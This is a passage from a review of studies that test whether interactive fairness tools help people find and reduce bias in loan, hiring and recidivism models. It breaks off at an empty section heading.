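In *FairSight*, Ahn and Lin (2019) demonstrate their tool with an invented credit analyst who ranks 250 German loan applicants, half of them women, and selects the top 45. Their main fairness measure is a ratio that compares how many qualified women and men are selected and how high they rank, with 1 meaning parity. The analyst raises it from 0.3 to 0.53 by deleting sex and then marital status, and to about 0.6 by deleting the status of the applicant's bank account. She then switches to an algorithm with a built-in fairness constraint, and the ratio rises to 1.26.

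Deleting three features by hand closed less than half of the gap, and the algorithm closed the rest and overshot in women's favour. Ahn and Lin still regard feature selection as the most critical stage. They report that an ordinary model trained on six features gave a fairer ranking than the constrained algorithm did with all nine. This supports the human contribution somewhat, although an automated search could also try deleting features. In the last step, the analyst sees that selecting 50 people instead of 45 improves the ratio by another 0.14 and adopts the new cutoff. Five more applicants can evidently shift this measure substantially, and she chose the cutoff after looking at the result.

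In Ahn and Lin's user study, twenty participants, mostly graduate students who knew machine learning, used FairSight and the What-If Tool on similar loan data. They scored 95 percent with FairSight and 80 percent with What-If on questions such as how fair the current ranking was. An answer counted as correct if the participant pointed to the relevant information on the screen. Participants spent 80 percent of their exploration time detecting and removing bias in features, but Ahn and Lin do not report how much bias the participants removed.

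Other tool builders stop before changing the model. *FairVis* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for finding subgroups that a model treats badly. Users can define subgroups themselves, or the software can cluster similar records and rank the clusters by a chosen measure. The paper demonstrates the tool with two invented scenarios instead of a user study. In one, a data scientist examines COMPAS and finds a false positive rate of 43 percent for Black men, compared with an average of about 29 percent. She then finds a suggested cluster of 249 people, mainly white women with felony charges, with a false positive rate of 39 percent.

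Without such a search, the data scientist might never have thought to check the group in her second discovery. But some of the excess could be chance. Only about 137 of the group's members did not reoffend, so the 39 percent rate has a standard error of roughly four percentage points, and the software listed the clusters with the highest rates first. She hypothesizes that the group was too small in the training data or that the model was too simple, but the scenario ends before she tests either hypothesis. Cabrera and colleagues leave automatic remedies to future work.

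Yan, Gu and colleagues (2020) provide better evidence on detection because they had other people operate their tool, Silva. It displays a causal graph beside several fairness measures. Thirty participants, half of them novices, used Silva on one dataset and AI Fairness 360 on another, then named the sources of unfairness. Yan and colleagues compared the answers with biases established by earlier research, using a score that falls when people miss real biases or report false ones. The average was 0.63 out of 1 with Silva and 0.35 with AI Fairness 360. Silva has no function for reducing bias, so the study ended after the detection phase.

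*Understanding User Sensemaking in Machine Learning* (Gu, Yan and Rzeszotarski, 2021), a follow-up by three of Silva's authors, gives a reason not to rely on users' satisfaction. The study recorded people thinking aloud as they used fairness tools. Tools built for exploration led them to form and test hypotheses. Tools that made recommendations gave them quick answers, and they were satisfied even though they had seen less information.

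The evaluation of *Visual Auditor* (Munechika, Wang and colleagues, 2022) relies almost entirely on user satisfaction. The tool uses an algorithm to find subgroups, defined by one or two features, on which a model performs poorly. It draws each subgroup as a circle, darker for worse performance and larger for more people. Four data scientists and engineers at Fiddler AI, where several of the tool's authors worked, tried it for an hour each. They explored a census or credit dataset and then filled in a questionnaire.

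The four experts gave an average rating of 6.25 out of 7 to the statement that the tool helps them mitigate bias. None of them was asked to mitigate any bias, and Munechika and colleagues list more actionable methods for doing so as future work. The rating is therefore best read as a prediction that the display would be useful. The experts' comments support a narrower claim. One said that large subgroups with poor performance immediately caught the eye, as the designers intended.

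### From one success to a reliable method

The people in these demonstrations had an advantage that ordinary users would lack, because the biases in their data were already known. FairVis, Silva, D-BIAS and Visual Auditor all use the Adult census data, whose gender gap is well known. Cabrera and colleagues chose their COMPAS scenario to show how an analyst could reach the conclusion that ProPublica had already published. Someone who knows the answer can go straight to the right chart, but an analyst with unfamiliar records has to decide which of many gaps are real and what caused them.

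Papers by other researchers also suggest that the tools are for expert users. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) describes FairVis as a tool for practitioners who already understand where bias might emerge. *Towards Responsible AI* (2022) describes FairSight as a tool for people familiar with machine learning, but notes that Silva is also meant for novices.

Even an unreliable method can easily produce a successful demonstration. If a procedure works in half of all attempts, builders who try it on three independent examples will have at least one success to publish 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³). This involves no dishonesty, since a demonstration is meant to show what a tool can do. Ghai and Mueller deserve credit for publishing the weak COMPAS result alongside the stronger ones.

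They also ran a test that shows how much the result depends on the operator, even with the same software and original records. Using the Adult data again, they doubled the strength of the arrows from gender to marital status and from marital status to income. The share of women with high incomes fell to 1 percent and the share of men rose to 38 percent, which widened the gap from 19 points to 37. The full set of edits from the main demonstration narrowed the gap to six points, and a milder set narrowed it to nine.

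Ghai and Mueller respond that organisations should choose the user responsibly and check the log of edits. The log can expose someone who strengthens the wrong arrow on purpose. It helps less when a well-meaning user overlooks an unfair path or considers it fair, because the log then contains no edit to question. The demonstrations show what an expert who knows the tool and wants to close the gap can do. Measuring how reliably anyone else would do so requires experiments in which participants retrain the models themselves.

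## Experiments in which participants change the model

Taka and colleagues ran two experiments in which members of the public gave feedback that changed a loan model. Participants couldn't see the effects of their feedback in study 1, but in study 2 they watched the fairness metrics DPR and AOD change as they worked. Several disparities grew in study 2, which comes closest to testing whether people reduce a disparity when they can see it.

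### Feedback without seeing the effect

In Study 1, Taka and colleagues used 70,000 records from the lender Home Credit to train a model to predict which clients would have trouble repaying. The model was an XGBoost classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and its 49 features included gender, marital status and age. The researchers showed its decisions on 1,000 other applications to 58 people, having asked anyone with a background in AI not to take part. Each person had 20 minutes to mark decisions as fair or unfair and to change the weights of features.

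The interface included measures of disparity, but participants had to look for them. To see the DPR for gender, for example, they had to click on gender in a causal graph, and only about a quarter of participants clicked on anything in that graph. More than half opened a list that linked acceptance rates to combinations of features. Many participants therefore judged loans without seeing a chart that compared men with women.

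Taka and colleagues retrained the model in three ways. The first used all the fair and unfair labels. The researchers added each labelled application to the training data, keeping the decision if the participant had marked it as fair and reversing it if the participant had marked it as unfair. The second used only the decisions marked as unfair. The third used both kinds of label and also applied the participants' feature weights.

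The 1,000 applications had no recorded outcomes, so each "fair" label added the model's own prediction to the training data as though it were a fact. This resembles the double counting that Daee and colleagues tried to correct.

The table gives results for the pooled models, which combined everyone's feedback. Taka and colleagues measured them on the 30,000 held-out records.

| | Original model | All labels | Unfair labels only | Labels and weights |
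|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 66.1% | 65.0% | 65.5% |
| DPR, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| DPR, marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| DPR, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| EOD, gender | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| EOD, marital status | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| EOD, age | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| AOD, gender | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| AOD, marital status | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
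| AOD, age | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The DPR and EOD improved for all three attributes in every version, but most of the gains were tiny, and some are too small to show after rounding. If the model accepted 600 of every 1,000 people of the favoured gender, raising the DPR from 0.76 to 0.77 would mean accepting 462 of every 1,000 people of the other gender instead of 456. The largest gain was for marital status, where the EOD fell from 0.23 to 0.19.

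Other measures got worse. Accuracy fell in all three versions, as did performance on the Theil index, which measures how unevenly a model's benefits fall across individuals. The predictive parity difference, which compares how reliable an acceptance is for each group, rose by 23 to 59 percent for gender, but it stayed small, starting at 0.02 and never exceeding 0.03.

Study 1 also lacked a comparison with random feedback. A model that accepts people at random has a DPR of about 1 and an EOD and AOD of about 0, because it treats every group alike. Wrong labels can push a model in that direction by making its predictions less reliable, so careless labelling might also produce slightly smaller gaps and slightly lower accuracy. Retraining the model on the same number of randomly reversed decisions would have shown how much the participants' judgement contributed.

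The researchers also built a separate model for each participant. About a quarter of the participants gave feedback that worsened the DPR for gender, and most of them also worsened it for the other attributes. Almost everyone improved the AOD for gender, but most worsened it for marital status and age. The participants' own age, gender and ethnicity did not predict who did well.

These individual results are averages over many models. The software retrained each person's model after every piece of feedback, and the fairness measures fluctuated so much that Taka and colleagues averaged them over all the versions. Averaging makes trends easier to see, but it doesn't show how fair each person's final model was. For example, if someone's successive models had DPRs of 0.70, 0.74, 0.78 and 0.82, the average would be 0.76, the same as the original model's, even though the final model is clearly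 better.

### When the crowd does better than its members

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found a sharper contrast between pooled and individual feedback. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) trained a logistic regression model on real loan decisions from a financial company. The model accepted foreigners at 0.718 times the rate for citizens, compared with 0.854 in the company's own decisions. The researchers analysed data from 388 participants, who saw the model's decisions on 300 applications and could suggest new feature weights for any of them. The interface charted acceptances and rejections for each value of an attribute, but did not calculate fairness measures or show the effect of a suggestion.

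Of the 388 participants, 230 suggested new weights. Nakao and colleagues averaged these suggestions, which raised the ratio for nationality from 0.718 to 0.814. They also applied each person's suggestions separately. This narrowed the gap for 115 people, whose ratios averaged 0.91, and widened it for the other 115, whose ratios averaged 0.63. The average across all 230 was 0.77, still better than the starting point.

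The gain from pooling suggestions did not depend on one type of participant. Nakao and colleagues also divided participants into 12 overlapping groups by their country's scores on cultural traits, such as tolerance of uncertainty. Each group's pooled suggestions raised the ratio, to between 0.792 and 0.888.

However, it is unclear whether the pooled suggestions would help new applicants. Nakao and colleagues averaged the weights separately for each application, kept the original weights where nobody had suggested a change, and then recalculated the decisions on the same 300 applications. This produced revised decisions but no single model that a lender could apply to other people. They also measured only one kind of disparity, for one attribute.

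The people who narrowed the nationality gap may have done so unintentionally, as a side effect of their opinions about lending. The weights they suggested for nationality did not differ significantly from those suggested by the people who widened the gap, but the two groups gave different weights to credit risk, joint mortgages and the type of loan.

On average, participants called the model's decision "unfair" in 24 percent of their judgements on a foreigner's application, compared with 16 percent for a citizen's. Nakao and colleagues take this as a sign that participants identified the problem. But about two-thirds of the "unfair" marks went to applications that the model had accepted, so participants objected more often to a loan than to a refusal. When asked how they had judged fairness, 26 percent of participants mentioned whether the applicant could afford the loan and 16 percent mentioned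 equality of opportunity.

### Feedback with a live display

Study 2 by Taka and colleagues gave participants the information the earlier experiments had withheld. The tool displayed the DPR and AOD for gender, marital status and age by default, along with bar charts of acceptances and rejections for each group. Whenever one of the 66 participants marked a decision as unfair or changed a weight, the tool retrained that person's model and updated the figures. Participants could undo their last change.

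Taka and colleagues later pooled the feedback in two ways, with and without the suggested weights.

| | Original model | Pooled, labels only | Pooled, labels and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| DPR, gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| DPR, marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| DPR, age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| AOD, gender | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| AOD, marital status | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
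| AOD, age | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

Both measures got worse for gender and age in both versions. The largest change was in the DPR for age, which fell from 0.68 to 0.53 when the pooled model included the weights. If the model accepted 80 of every 100 people in the most favoured age group, acceptances in the least favoured group would fall from about 54 to 42 per 100. But for marital status, the DPR rose to 0.75 with labels alone, and the AOD improved slightly in both versions.

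Taka and colleagues describe the changes for gender as slight and write that its DPR remained above 0.8. The DPR did remain above 0.8 in the version with labels alone, but their table gives 0.78 for the version with weights. The fall from 0.85 to 0.78 and the rise in the AOD from 0.14 to 0.20 are more informative than whether the DPR crossed the cutoff.

Some of these changes could be due to chance, because the test set had only 1,000 records. If it contained equal numbers of men and women and the model accepted about 60 percent of applicants, a DPR near 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.04. The error in a comparison between two models would be smaller, since both were tested on the same records. The drop from 0.85 to 0.83 could easily be noise, but the drop for age is harder to attribute to chance. The tool also seems to have calculated the figures on the screen from this same test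 set. Such reuse would normally make the results look better, so it is unlikely to explain why they got worse.

Participants saw only how their own feedback changed their own model, not how the pooled model deteriorated, so the individual models are a fairer test of the display. For gender, the average DPR fell from 0.85 to 0.83 or 0.84, depending on the version, and the average AOD worsened by 5 to 6 percent. For age, the average AOD improved by 5 to 7 percent, but the average DPR worsened by 6 to 7 percent, although participants could see both measures.

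These results contrast sharply with those of Nakao and colleagues. Pooling helps when people's mistakes point in different directions and cancel out. In study 2, the pooled model with weights lost 23 percent of its DPR for age, while the individual models with weights lost about 6 percent on average, so the feedback evidently accumulated instead of cancelling out. This may be partly because everyone saw the applications in the same order. Many people gave feedback on the same applications, which filled the pooled training data with near-duplicates whose labels sometimes conflicted.

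### What participants looked at

Participants in study 2 used the display. When asked how they had checked fairness, 39 mentioned the bar charts of acceptances and rejections, 36 mentioned the DPR and 29 mentioned the AOD. But 35 said they had looked through applications and relied on intuition, and 27 had sorted or filtered the list to look for patterns.

Participants also found the work hard. On a standard workload questionnaire, whose scales usually have 21 steps, the average rating was 17.2 for mental demand and 17.0 for effort. Twenty-one people described the interface as complex or confusing, and 17 said there was too much information or too little time, although 11 called it simple and clear. Taka and colleagues recommend giving people at least an hour instead of 20 minutes.

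More time might not be enough, because the figures may have been hard to learn from. In study 1, the measures fluctuated so much after each piece of feedback that the researchers had to average them to find a trend. Participants in study 2 apparently saw the raw figures, which came from a much smaller test set. Someone who marked a decision as unfair and saw the DPR fall by 0.01 could not tell whether the judgement or a slight shift in the model during retraining had caused the drop, and undoing the change would remove the drop from the screen in either case.

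### Why the two studies do not isolate the display

The DPR for gender rose in study 1 and fell in study 2, but the studies differ in too many other ways to conclude that the display made people's feedback worse. Study 2 used 10,000 training records instead of 70,000, and its original model was already fairer, which left less room for improvement. Participants saw 100 applications instead of 1,000. They could no longer mark a decision as fair, and the tool locked each application once they had given feedback on it. The new interface also left out the causal graph and the chart of similar applicants. Unlike study 1, study 2 did not try to exclude people with a background in AI.

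Neither study included a group that used the same tool with the fairness figures hidden, so Study 2 does not show what its participants would have done without those figures. They might have made the gaps for gender and age even wider.

### Other ideas of fairness

Taka and colleagues explain the mixed results differently, suggesting that participants may have been pursuing kinds of fairness that the DPR and AOD don't measure. The weight changes in study 1 support this. More participants (39) changed the weight of car ownership than of any other attribute, and they cut it by 63 percent on average. The 28 who adjusted gender cut its weight by an average of 73 percent. But those who adjusted age raised its weight by an average of 63 percent, and those who adjusted marital status raised its weight by an average of 134 percent. The people who adjusted age may have thought it fair for a lender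 to consider it, in which case a low DPR for age would not have troubled them.

Before starting Study 2, participants chose among views of fairness. Thirty-one of the 66 chose the view that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them. Another 25 chose the view that protected groups should not be disproportionately disadvantaged, which is closer to what the DPR and AOD measure. Nine preferred that similar people receive similar treatment.

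Taka and colleagues matched the most popular answer with counterfactual fairness, which they measured by changing a person's protected attribute, leaving everything else the same and checking whether the model's decision changed. On this measure, the pooled models hardly differed from the original. The score for marital status rose from 0.92 to 0.93 or 0.94, and the scores for gender and age moved by no more than 0.01. With the individual models, the age score rose slightly more, from 0.85 to 0.87.

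The explanation is therefore plausible, but it makes the results only somewhat more encouraging. On the measure closest to the most common view, participants made the model neither much better nor much worse. That measure can also miss bias, since a model that ignored gender completely would score a perfect 1 even if proxies led it to reject far more women. It would be more informative to know whether the 25 people who cared about disadvantaged groups narrowed the gaps more than the others did, but Taka and colleagues do not report this.

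If the explanation lets any change count as an improvement by some unstated standard, no result could show that the feedback failed. Study 2 asked people what they considered fair before they started, but this helps only if the researchers then judge each person's model by that answer.

### Negotiating changes in a group

In *FAIRPLAY*, Behzad, Singh and colleagues (2025) turned D-BIAS, Ghai and Mueller's causal-graph editor, into a game in which five players negotiate their disagreements about fairness. The players take the roles of an employer, a manager, a co-worker, a union representative and a hiring agency. They take turns strengthening or weakening the arrows in a causal graph of the invented hiring data that Ghai and Mueller had used. After each move, the software generates a new dataset and shows how many people in each subgroup would get the job. The game ends when all five players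 accept the result.

Behzad and colleagues ran the game with four groups. In three of them, volunteers from a computer science department played roles with preset goals. In the fourth, the players had work experience related to their roles and chose their own goals. All four groups reached agreement. According to the abstract, this took about five rounds, but the games lasted five, two, three and three rounds.

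| | Before | After, across the four games |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.63 to 0.69 |
| F1 score | 0.58 | 0.44 to 0.53 |
| Individual bias (lower is better) | 22.11 | 0.04 to 3.21 |
| Parity score (higher is better) | 35.96 | 45.86 to 47.69 |

Parity improved in every game, but three of the four groups lost 13 percentage points of accuracy. If Behzad and colleagues measured accuracy against the original hiring outcomes, the loss is severe, because a model that rejected everyone would have been correct at least 74 percent of the time. As with D-BIAS, the drop in individual bias may come largely from the regression equations that generate the new data.

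Behzad and colleagues hid these four measures from the players to avoid overloading them, so each group agreed to its final graph without knowing how much its edits had reduced accuracy. The experiment also had no comparison group, such as five people who discussed the problem without the tool or one person who edited the graph alone.

Recordings of the games suggest that many participants reduced the influence of protected attributes because they already believed it was wrong, and that the display of outcomes had little to do with it. Before playing, 73 percent of participants said they judged an action by whether it is right in itself and not by its results. Behzad and colleagues observed that such players weakened the arrows from age, race and gender whatever the outcome charts showed, and paid those charts little attention. The other players watched the charts closely and adjusted the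 arrows to get better results for the candidates they favoured.

### Tools with and without fairness information

To find out what a display adds, researchers need to compare people who have it with people who don't. Shrestha's master's thesis, *Help or Hinder?* (2023), made this comparison with 200 online participants, although they ranked people rather than classifying them. Participants had to combine three teachers' rankings of 30 students into one ranking for awarding scholarships. Half used FairFuse, which displays fairness measures and can generate fairer rankings automatically. The other half used ConsensusFuse, a version without these features.

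The main measure, attribute rank parity (ARP), compares every pair of students from different racial groups. A group's score is the share of its pairs in which its own member ranks higher, so 0.5 means that the group is neither favoured nor disadvantaged. ARP is the gap between the highest and lowest group scores. If two students from group A and two from group B are ranked in the order A, B, A, B, the student from group A ranks higher in three of the four mixed pairs. Group A therefore scores 0.75, group B scores 0.25, and the ARP is 0.5.

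The final rankings had an average ARP of 0.15 with FairFuse and 0.31 with ConsensusFuse. The two groups' rankings were about equally faithful to the teachers' preferences, so FairFuse users gave up little to reach the lower ARP. A few ConsensusFuse users also reached a low ARP by moving students by hand, but their rankings were much less faithful to those preferences.

This is a large effect, but the display may not have caused it. FairFuse users had a slider that set the maximum ARP, and an algorithm then produced a ranking that met the limit. A user who understood none of the charts could still bring the ARP to 0 by moving the slider all the way. One participant wrote, "Fairness threshold [of] 1 seems to do the job?" ConsensusFuse had neither the charts nor the slider, so the experiment measures only their combined effect. A third group with the charts but no slider would have separated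 the two.

Shrestha also told all the participants to produce a ranking that did not favour or disadvantage any racial group. The result therefore shows that the package helps people reach a goal they are given, but not whether seeing a disparity would make them adopt that goal. The experiment measured success with ARP, the same metric that FairFuse displayed and its algorithm controlled, so it doesn't show whether the rankings were fairer in other ways.

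The fairness scores seemed to distract users from other information. When asked which teacher's ranking differed most from the combined one, many FairFuse users compared the fairness scores, even though another panel showed the similarity between rankings directly. Two rankings can have the same ARP and still put individual students in very different positions.

*JupyterLab in Retrograde* (Harrison, Bryson and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of fairness information. The trial gave 51 data scientists a dataset and asked them to build a classifier that approves or denies loans. The tool it tested, Retrograde, runs inside a programming notebook and displays notifications about the user's data and model, such as columns that record race or gender, possible proxies for them, missing values that are more common in some groups, and differences in the model's performance between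 groups. Participants saw the notifications throughout the task, only at the end, or never.

Participants who saw the notifications throughout were much less likely than those who never saw them to use protected attributes such as race to make predictions. They were also more likely to fill in missing values instead of deleting every incomplete record, which can remove more people from some groups than from others. As a group, they built models with smaller differences in F1 score between races. Some participants said a notification had prompted these choices.

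This is the best evidence that fairness information can change the models people build. Retrograde had no slider that made the changes for them, and the people who received no notifications did not calculate the same information themselves, although they had the skills. Harrison and colleagues also found that people who used Retrograde were more sceptical of their models and less comfortable deploying them. Such scepticism is useful when a model has known problems, and it contrasts with the satisfaction ratings that tool builders often collect.

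But the trial had only about 17 people in each condition, and the notifications did more than display a disparity. Telling participants that a column contains a protected attribute is close to advising them not to use it. That advice is easy to follow, but following it may achieve little if proxies remain. The smaller gap in F1 scores is stronger evidence, but it is only one measure, and groups with equal F1 scores can still have unequal acceptance rates. The participants were also building new models, which is in one respect easier than repairing an existing one, because they could avoid a bad choice before anything depended on it.

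A smaller experiment suggests that part of a display's effect may come from reminding people that fairness matters. In *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 data scientists to build models from German credit records and the Adult census data. In one condition, participants had an ordinary programming notebook. In another, the notebook began with a short story about bias, such as the history of discrimination in lending. In a third, they used Aequitas, an open-source toolkit that audits a model for disparities between groups.

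Both the story and the toolkit, Aequitas, led people to work more responsibly and produce fairer models, without reducing accuracy. Aequitas improved the fairness measures more but required more mental effort, while the story affected motivation more. People who could relate to the disadvantaged group responded more strongly. With so few participants, one or two unusually conscientious people could have shifted the results, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

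Even so, without a story condition, any difference between a group that sees fairness charts and a group that is told nothing about fairness could come from the reminder about fairness rather than the information in the charts. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* avoids part of this problem by also comparing its bias charts with AI advice that has no charts, but its 48 participants decided parole cases and could not change the model. Among the experiments on model adjustment, only Dong and colleagues included a condition that raised the subject of fairness without measuring it.

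## Experiments on whether people notice and understand displayed bias

When a gap widens after someone adjusts a model, the person may have misread the display, or may have read it correctly and pursued a different aim. Researchers can't tell which happened by measuring the retrained model. Other researchers have tested people's understanding directly, usually with tools that let them inspect a model but not change it.

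People who call a display clear may mean that viewers can do any of four things. The invented hiring model, for example, accepts 90 percent of qualified men and 70 percent of qualified women. Reading the chart means seeing those two figures. Understanding the metric includes knowing that both figures leave out unqualified applicants. Identifying the affected group means recognising that women lose out, and perhaps that older women lose out most. Knowing what would fix the gap means telling whether the employer needs more data, better labels or a different threshold. Someone can do one of these without the others, and most experiments test only one or two.

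### Finding the worst-off group

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested 35 human resources (HR) employees and 35 job seekers with FairAware, a dashboard that shows how a job-matching algorithm treats different groups. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and planted biases in the data. The algorithm scores candidates by the share of a vacancy's required skills that they have, and each vacancy requires 10 to 12 skills from a pool of 18. Women received two fewer skills on average, as did candidates aged 54 or over, which lowers their expected score by 2/18, or about 11 percentage points.

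FairAware displays four metrics for each group. Group balance compares the group's rate of job suggestions with the average rate. The impact ratio divides the group's rate by that of the most favoured group. Consistency is the share of a candidate's most similar peers who got the same recommendation. What-if fairness is another name for counterfactual fairness. The dashboard combines all four into an overall fairness score, using weights the user can set. It marks good and bad values in traffic-light colours.

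Participants chose an attribute they considered important and named the group that experienced the most bias on it. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong, although only four of those named the wrong group. The 95 percent confidence interval for this 60 percent success rate is roughly 49 to 71 percent, so it is likely but not certain that most such people would succeed.

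The task required little more than reading the chart. Verheyden and colleagues needed each participant's weights to mark the answers, because different weights produce different fairness scores. The right answer was apparently, therefore, the group with the worst score on that participant's screen. The question also assumed there was a bias to find, so it couldn't show whether participants would have recognised a harmless difference.

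Time spent on the task was the only significant predictor of success, apart from a modest tendency for younger people to do better. HR employees did no better than job seekers, and experienced HR employees did no better than newcomers. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that people can find bias if they have enough time. But careful people probably both take longer and answer better, so giving a hurried person more time might not help.

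Participants could change how much each metric counted toward the fairness score, but they could not change the algorithm. Suppose a group's four metrics, on a common scale, are 90, 80, 60 and 50. With equal weights, its fairness score is 70. If a participant gives the first two metrics 40 percent of the weight each and the others 10 percent each, the score rises to 79, but the group's job suggestions stay the same.

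### Understanding the metrics

Verheyden and colleagues also wrote a nine-question test of understanding, worth 12.5 points. Factual questions were worth 16 percent of the points, predictions 36 percent, and explanations in the participant's own words 48 percent. For one prediction, participants had to say what happens to the fairness score if a group's balance worsens from 1.3 to −20 percent. Questions about the overall fairness score were worth 72 percent of the points, and definitions of individual metrics only 16 percent.

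The median score was 39.6 percent before the tasks and 43.2 percent afterwards, a difference of less than half a point on the test. Participants had completed a tutorial before the first test, so they were not new to the tool. They also answered the same questions twice, and no comparison group retook the test without using the dashboard, so practice may explain some of the gain. Neither score predicted who would find the worst-off group, so people could evidently identify the lowest number without knowing how it was calculated.

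Two of the questions covered the impact ratio. In the first, participants had to choose the correct meaning of a ratio of 0.75 from a list, and in the next, they had to explain the metric themselves. The table shows their results after the tasks.

| Explanation of the impact ratio | Full marks | Half marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right option (43 people) | 20 | 7 | 16 |
| Chose a wrong option or "I don't know" (27 people) | 8 | 5 | 14 |

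Sixteen people chose the right meaning and then got no marks for their explanation, although the right option was still on the screen. Some had probably guessed, and others may not have bothered to write a proper answer. Eight people explained the ratio fully after choosing the wrong meaning from the list. The impact ratio is also easy to get backwards. Verheyden and colleagues write in their discussion that a high ratio is a sign of unfairness, but by their own definition a ratio near 1 means nearly equal rates.

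Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. Their self-rated understanding of the tool had a correlation of only 0.26 with their test results, but 0.51 with their self-reported familiarity with fairness metrics. People who found the work demanding also tended to feel that they understood less, whether or not they actually did. Seven participants named the dashboard's causal graph as its most helpful part, but only two of them used it for its intended task, and two others misread it in the test. Five people who complained that the graph was hard to interpret got full marks on the questions about it.

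Lay people may still be able to learn fairness metrics, despite the low score on this test. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people with no AI background to devise their own criteria for a fair credit model. Afterwards, they averaged 88.9 out of 100 on ten questions about fairness concepts. All ten were multiple choice, whereas six of FairAware's nine questions were open-ended. A researcher also sat with each participant, explained every metric with illustrated cards and helped turn rough ideas into formulas, while FairAware's participants worked alone online. The two results are compatible if people can learn these metrics from a teacher but learn much less from a dashboard.

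### Teaching a metric with charts

*Exploring Visualization for Fairness in AI Education* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at the University of Utah that tested more directly whether charts help people learn a metric. The researchers had built a teaching module for business students that covers how models learn, how to measure bias and how to reduce it. The experiment used only the material on disparate impact, which, like the DPR, is a ratio of acceptance rates. They recruited 413 students and analysed the results of 382, after excluding those who had studied computer science.

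One group read an explanation with text and simple tables of correct and incorrect predictions. A second group also saw a chart of the metric, and a third could change the numbers in the tables and see the chart change. All three groups took a test before reading and scored about 17 percent on average. They then answered the same questions again, followed by new and harder ones.

On the repeated questions, both chart groups improved by about 13 percentage points more than the text group. The confidence intervals ran from about 1 to 25 points, so the benefit could be trivial or large. On the harder questions, accuracy was low in all three groups and did not differ significantly. The charts helped students remember what they had read but did not detectably help them apply it.

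The experiment provides little evidence about interactive charts, because only 16 of the 122 students who could change the numbers did so. The other 106 in effect saw a still picture. Seven of the 16 said that the interaction had helped them, but they may have been the most interested students. The low use also contradicts what tool builders often assume, that users will explore whatever a tool offers.

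### What a display leads people to notice

Two older experiments tested how the form of a display affects what people notice. *The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (Law, Malik and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of presenting the same kind of automatic bias report. The participants were 16 people at a large technology company who had trained machine learning models. Six had checked a model for bias before.

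The participants audited two fictional models that rated employees as below, meeting or above requirements. For every combination of sex and ethnicity, a tool calculated ten measures, such as accuracy and the true positive rate, and flagged those that differed significantly from their values for everyone else. One version of the tool displayed all the measures and highlighted the 12 it had flagged. The other listed only the flagged ones, and users had to click on a group's name to see the rest. Every participant spent up to ten minutes with each version and bookmarked the measures they thought deserved further investigation.

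| Average per participant | All measures, flags highlighted | List of flagged measures |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged measures bookmarked | 7.31 | 8.19 |
| Unflagged measures bookmarked | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| Share of bookmarks that were flagged | 77.5% | 94.1% |
| Minutes spent | 7.73 | 6.58 |

Of the four differences, only those in unflagged measures and in the share of flagged bookmarks were statistically significant. With the list, participants seldom looked beyond what the software had picked out, even though the researchers had told them how to see everything.

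Some of their reasons for bookmarking unflagged measures were good. One participant worried about employees whom the model wrongly rated as below requirements, because that mistake would do the most harm. Another noticed that a group with low accuracy had few examples in the training data. A significance test doesn't account for either concern, so a list that discourages people from looking further reduces what human reviewers can add.

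Law and colleagues recorded only what people chose, not whether they were right. The researchers had not planted any biases, and some of the 12 flags could have been false alarms because the software made many comparisons at the 5 percent significance level. The extra bookmarks in the full display may therefore have been real problems or chance differences. Seven participants preferred the full display, eight preferred the list and one was neutral.

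Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, studied explanations of individual predictions. They trained a simple model to predict reoffending from COMPAS data on Black and white defendants, and a second version on data that an algorithm had altered to reduce racial bias. They then recruited 160 online workers in the United States and gave each of them one version of the model and one of four explanations:

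- a list of plus and minus signs showing how much each feature counts in the model
- the percentage of people in the training data with each feature who had the predicted outcome
- the changes to this defendant's details that would reverse the prediction
- the percentage of past defendants with identical details who had the predicted outcome

Each participant saw six defendants and rated how fairly the software made each prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. In two cases, changing the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. Participants rated those predictions as less fair, and they rated the altered model as fairer than the original. The two explanations that focused on the individual defendant exposed the race-dependent cases better than the two that described the whole model, although the evidence for this was weaker.

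The explanation that listed possible changes stated that a different race would have changed the outcome, so participants only had to read a sentence to notice the problem. Race-dependent cases made up a third of the cases participants saw but only about 2 percent of the test data. Someone who looked at six defendants chosen at random would have had roughly a 12 percent chance of seeing at least one, so explanations of single cases can be a poor way to find a bias even when they show it clearly.

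A fairness rating also depends on both what people notice and what they believe. About a third of participants considered it fair, or neither fair nor unfair, to use race in predicting crime. That group did not rate the original model as less fair than the altered one. They may have understood the explanation and seen nothing wrong, but a participant who had missed the role of race could have given the same rating. Dodge and colleagues could not have shown that prior views matter without asking about them separately.

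### Trust and choice as substitutes for understanding

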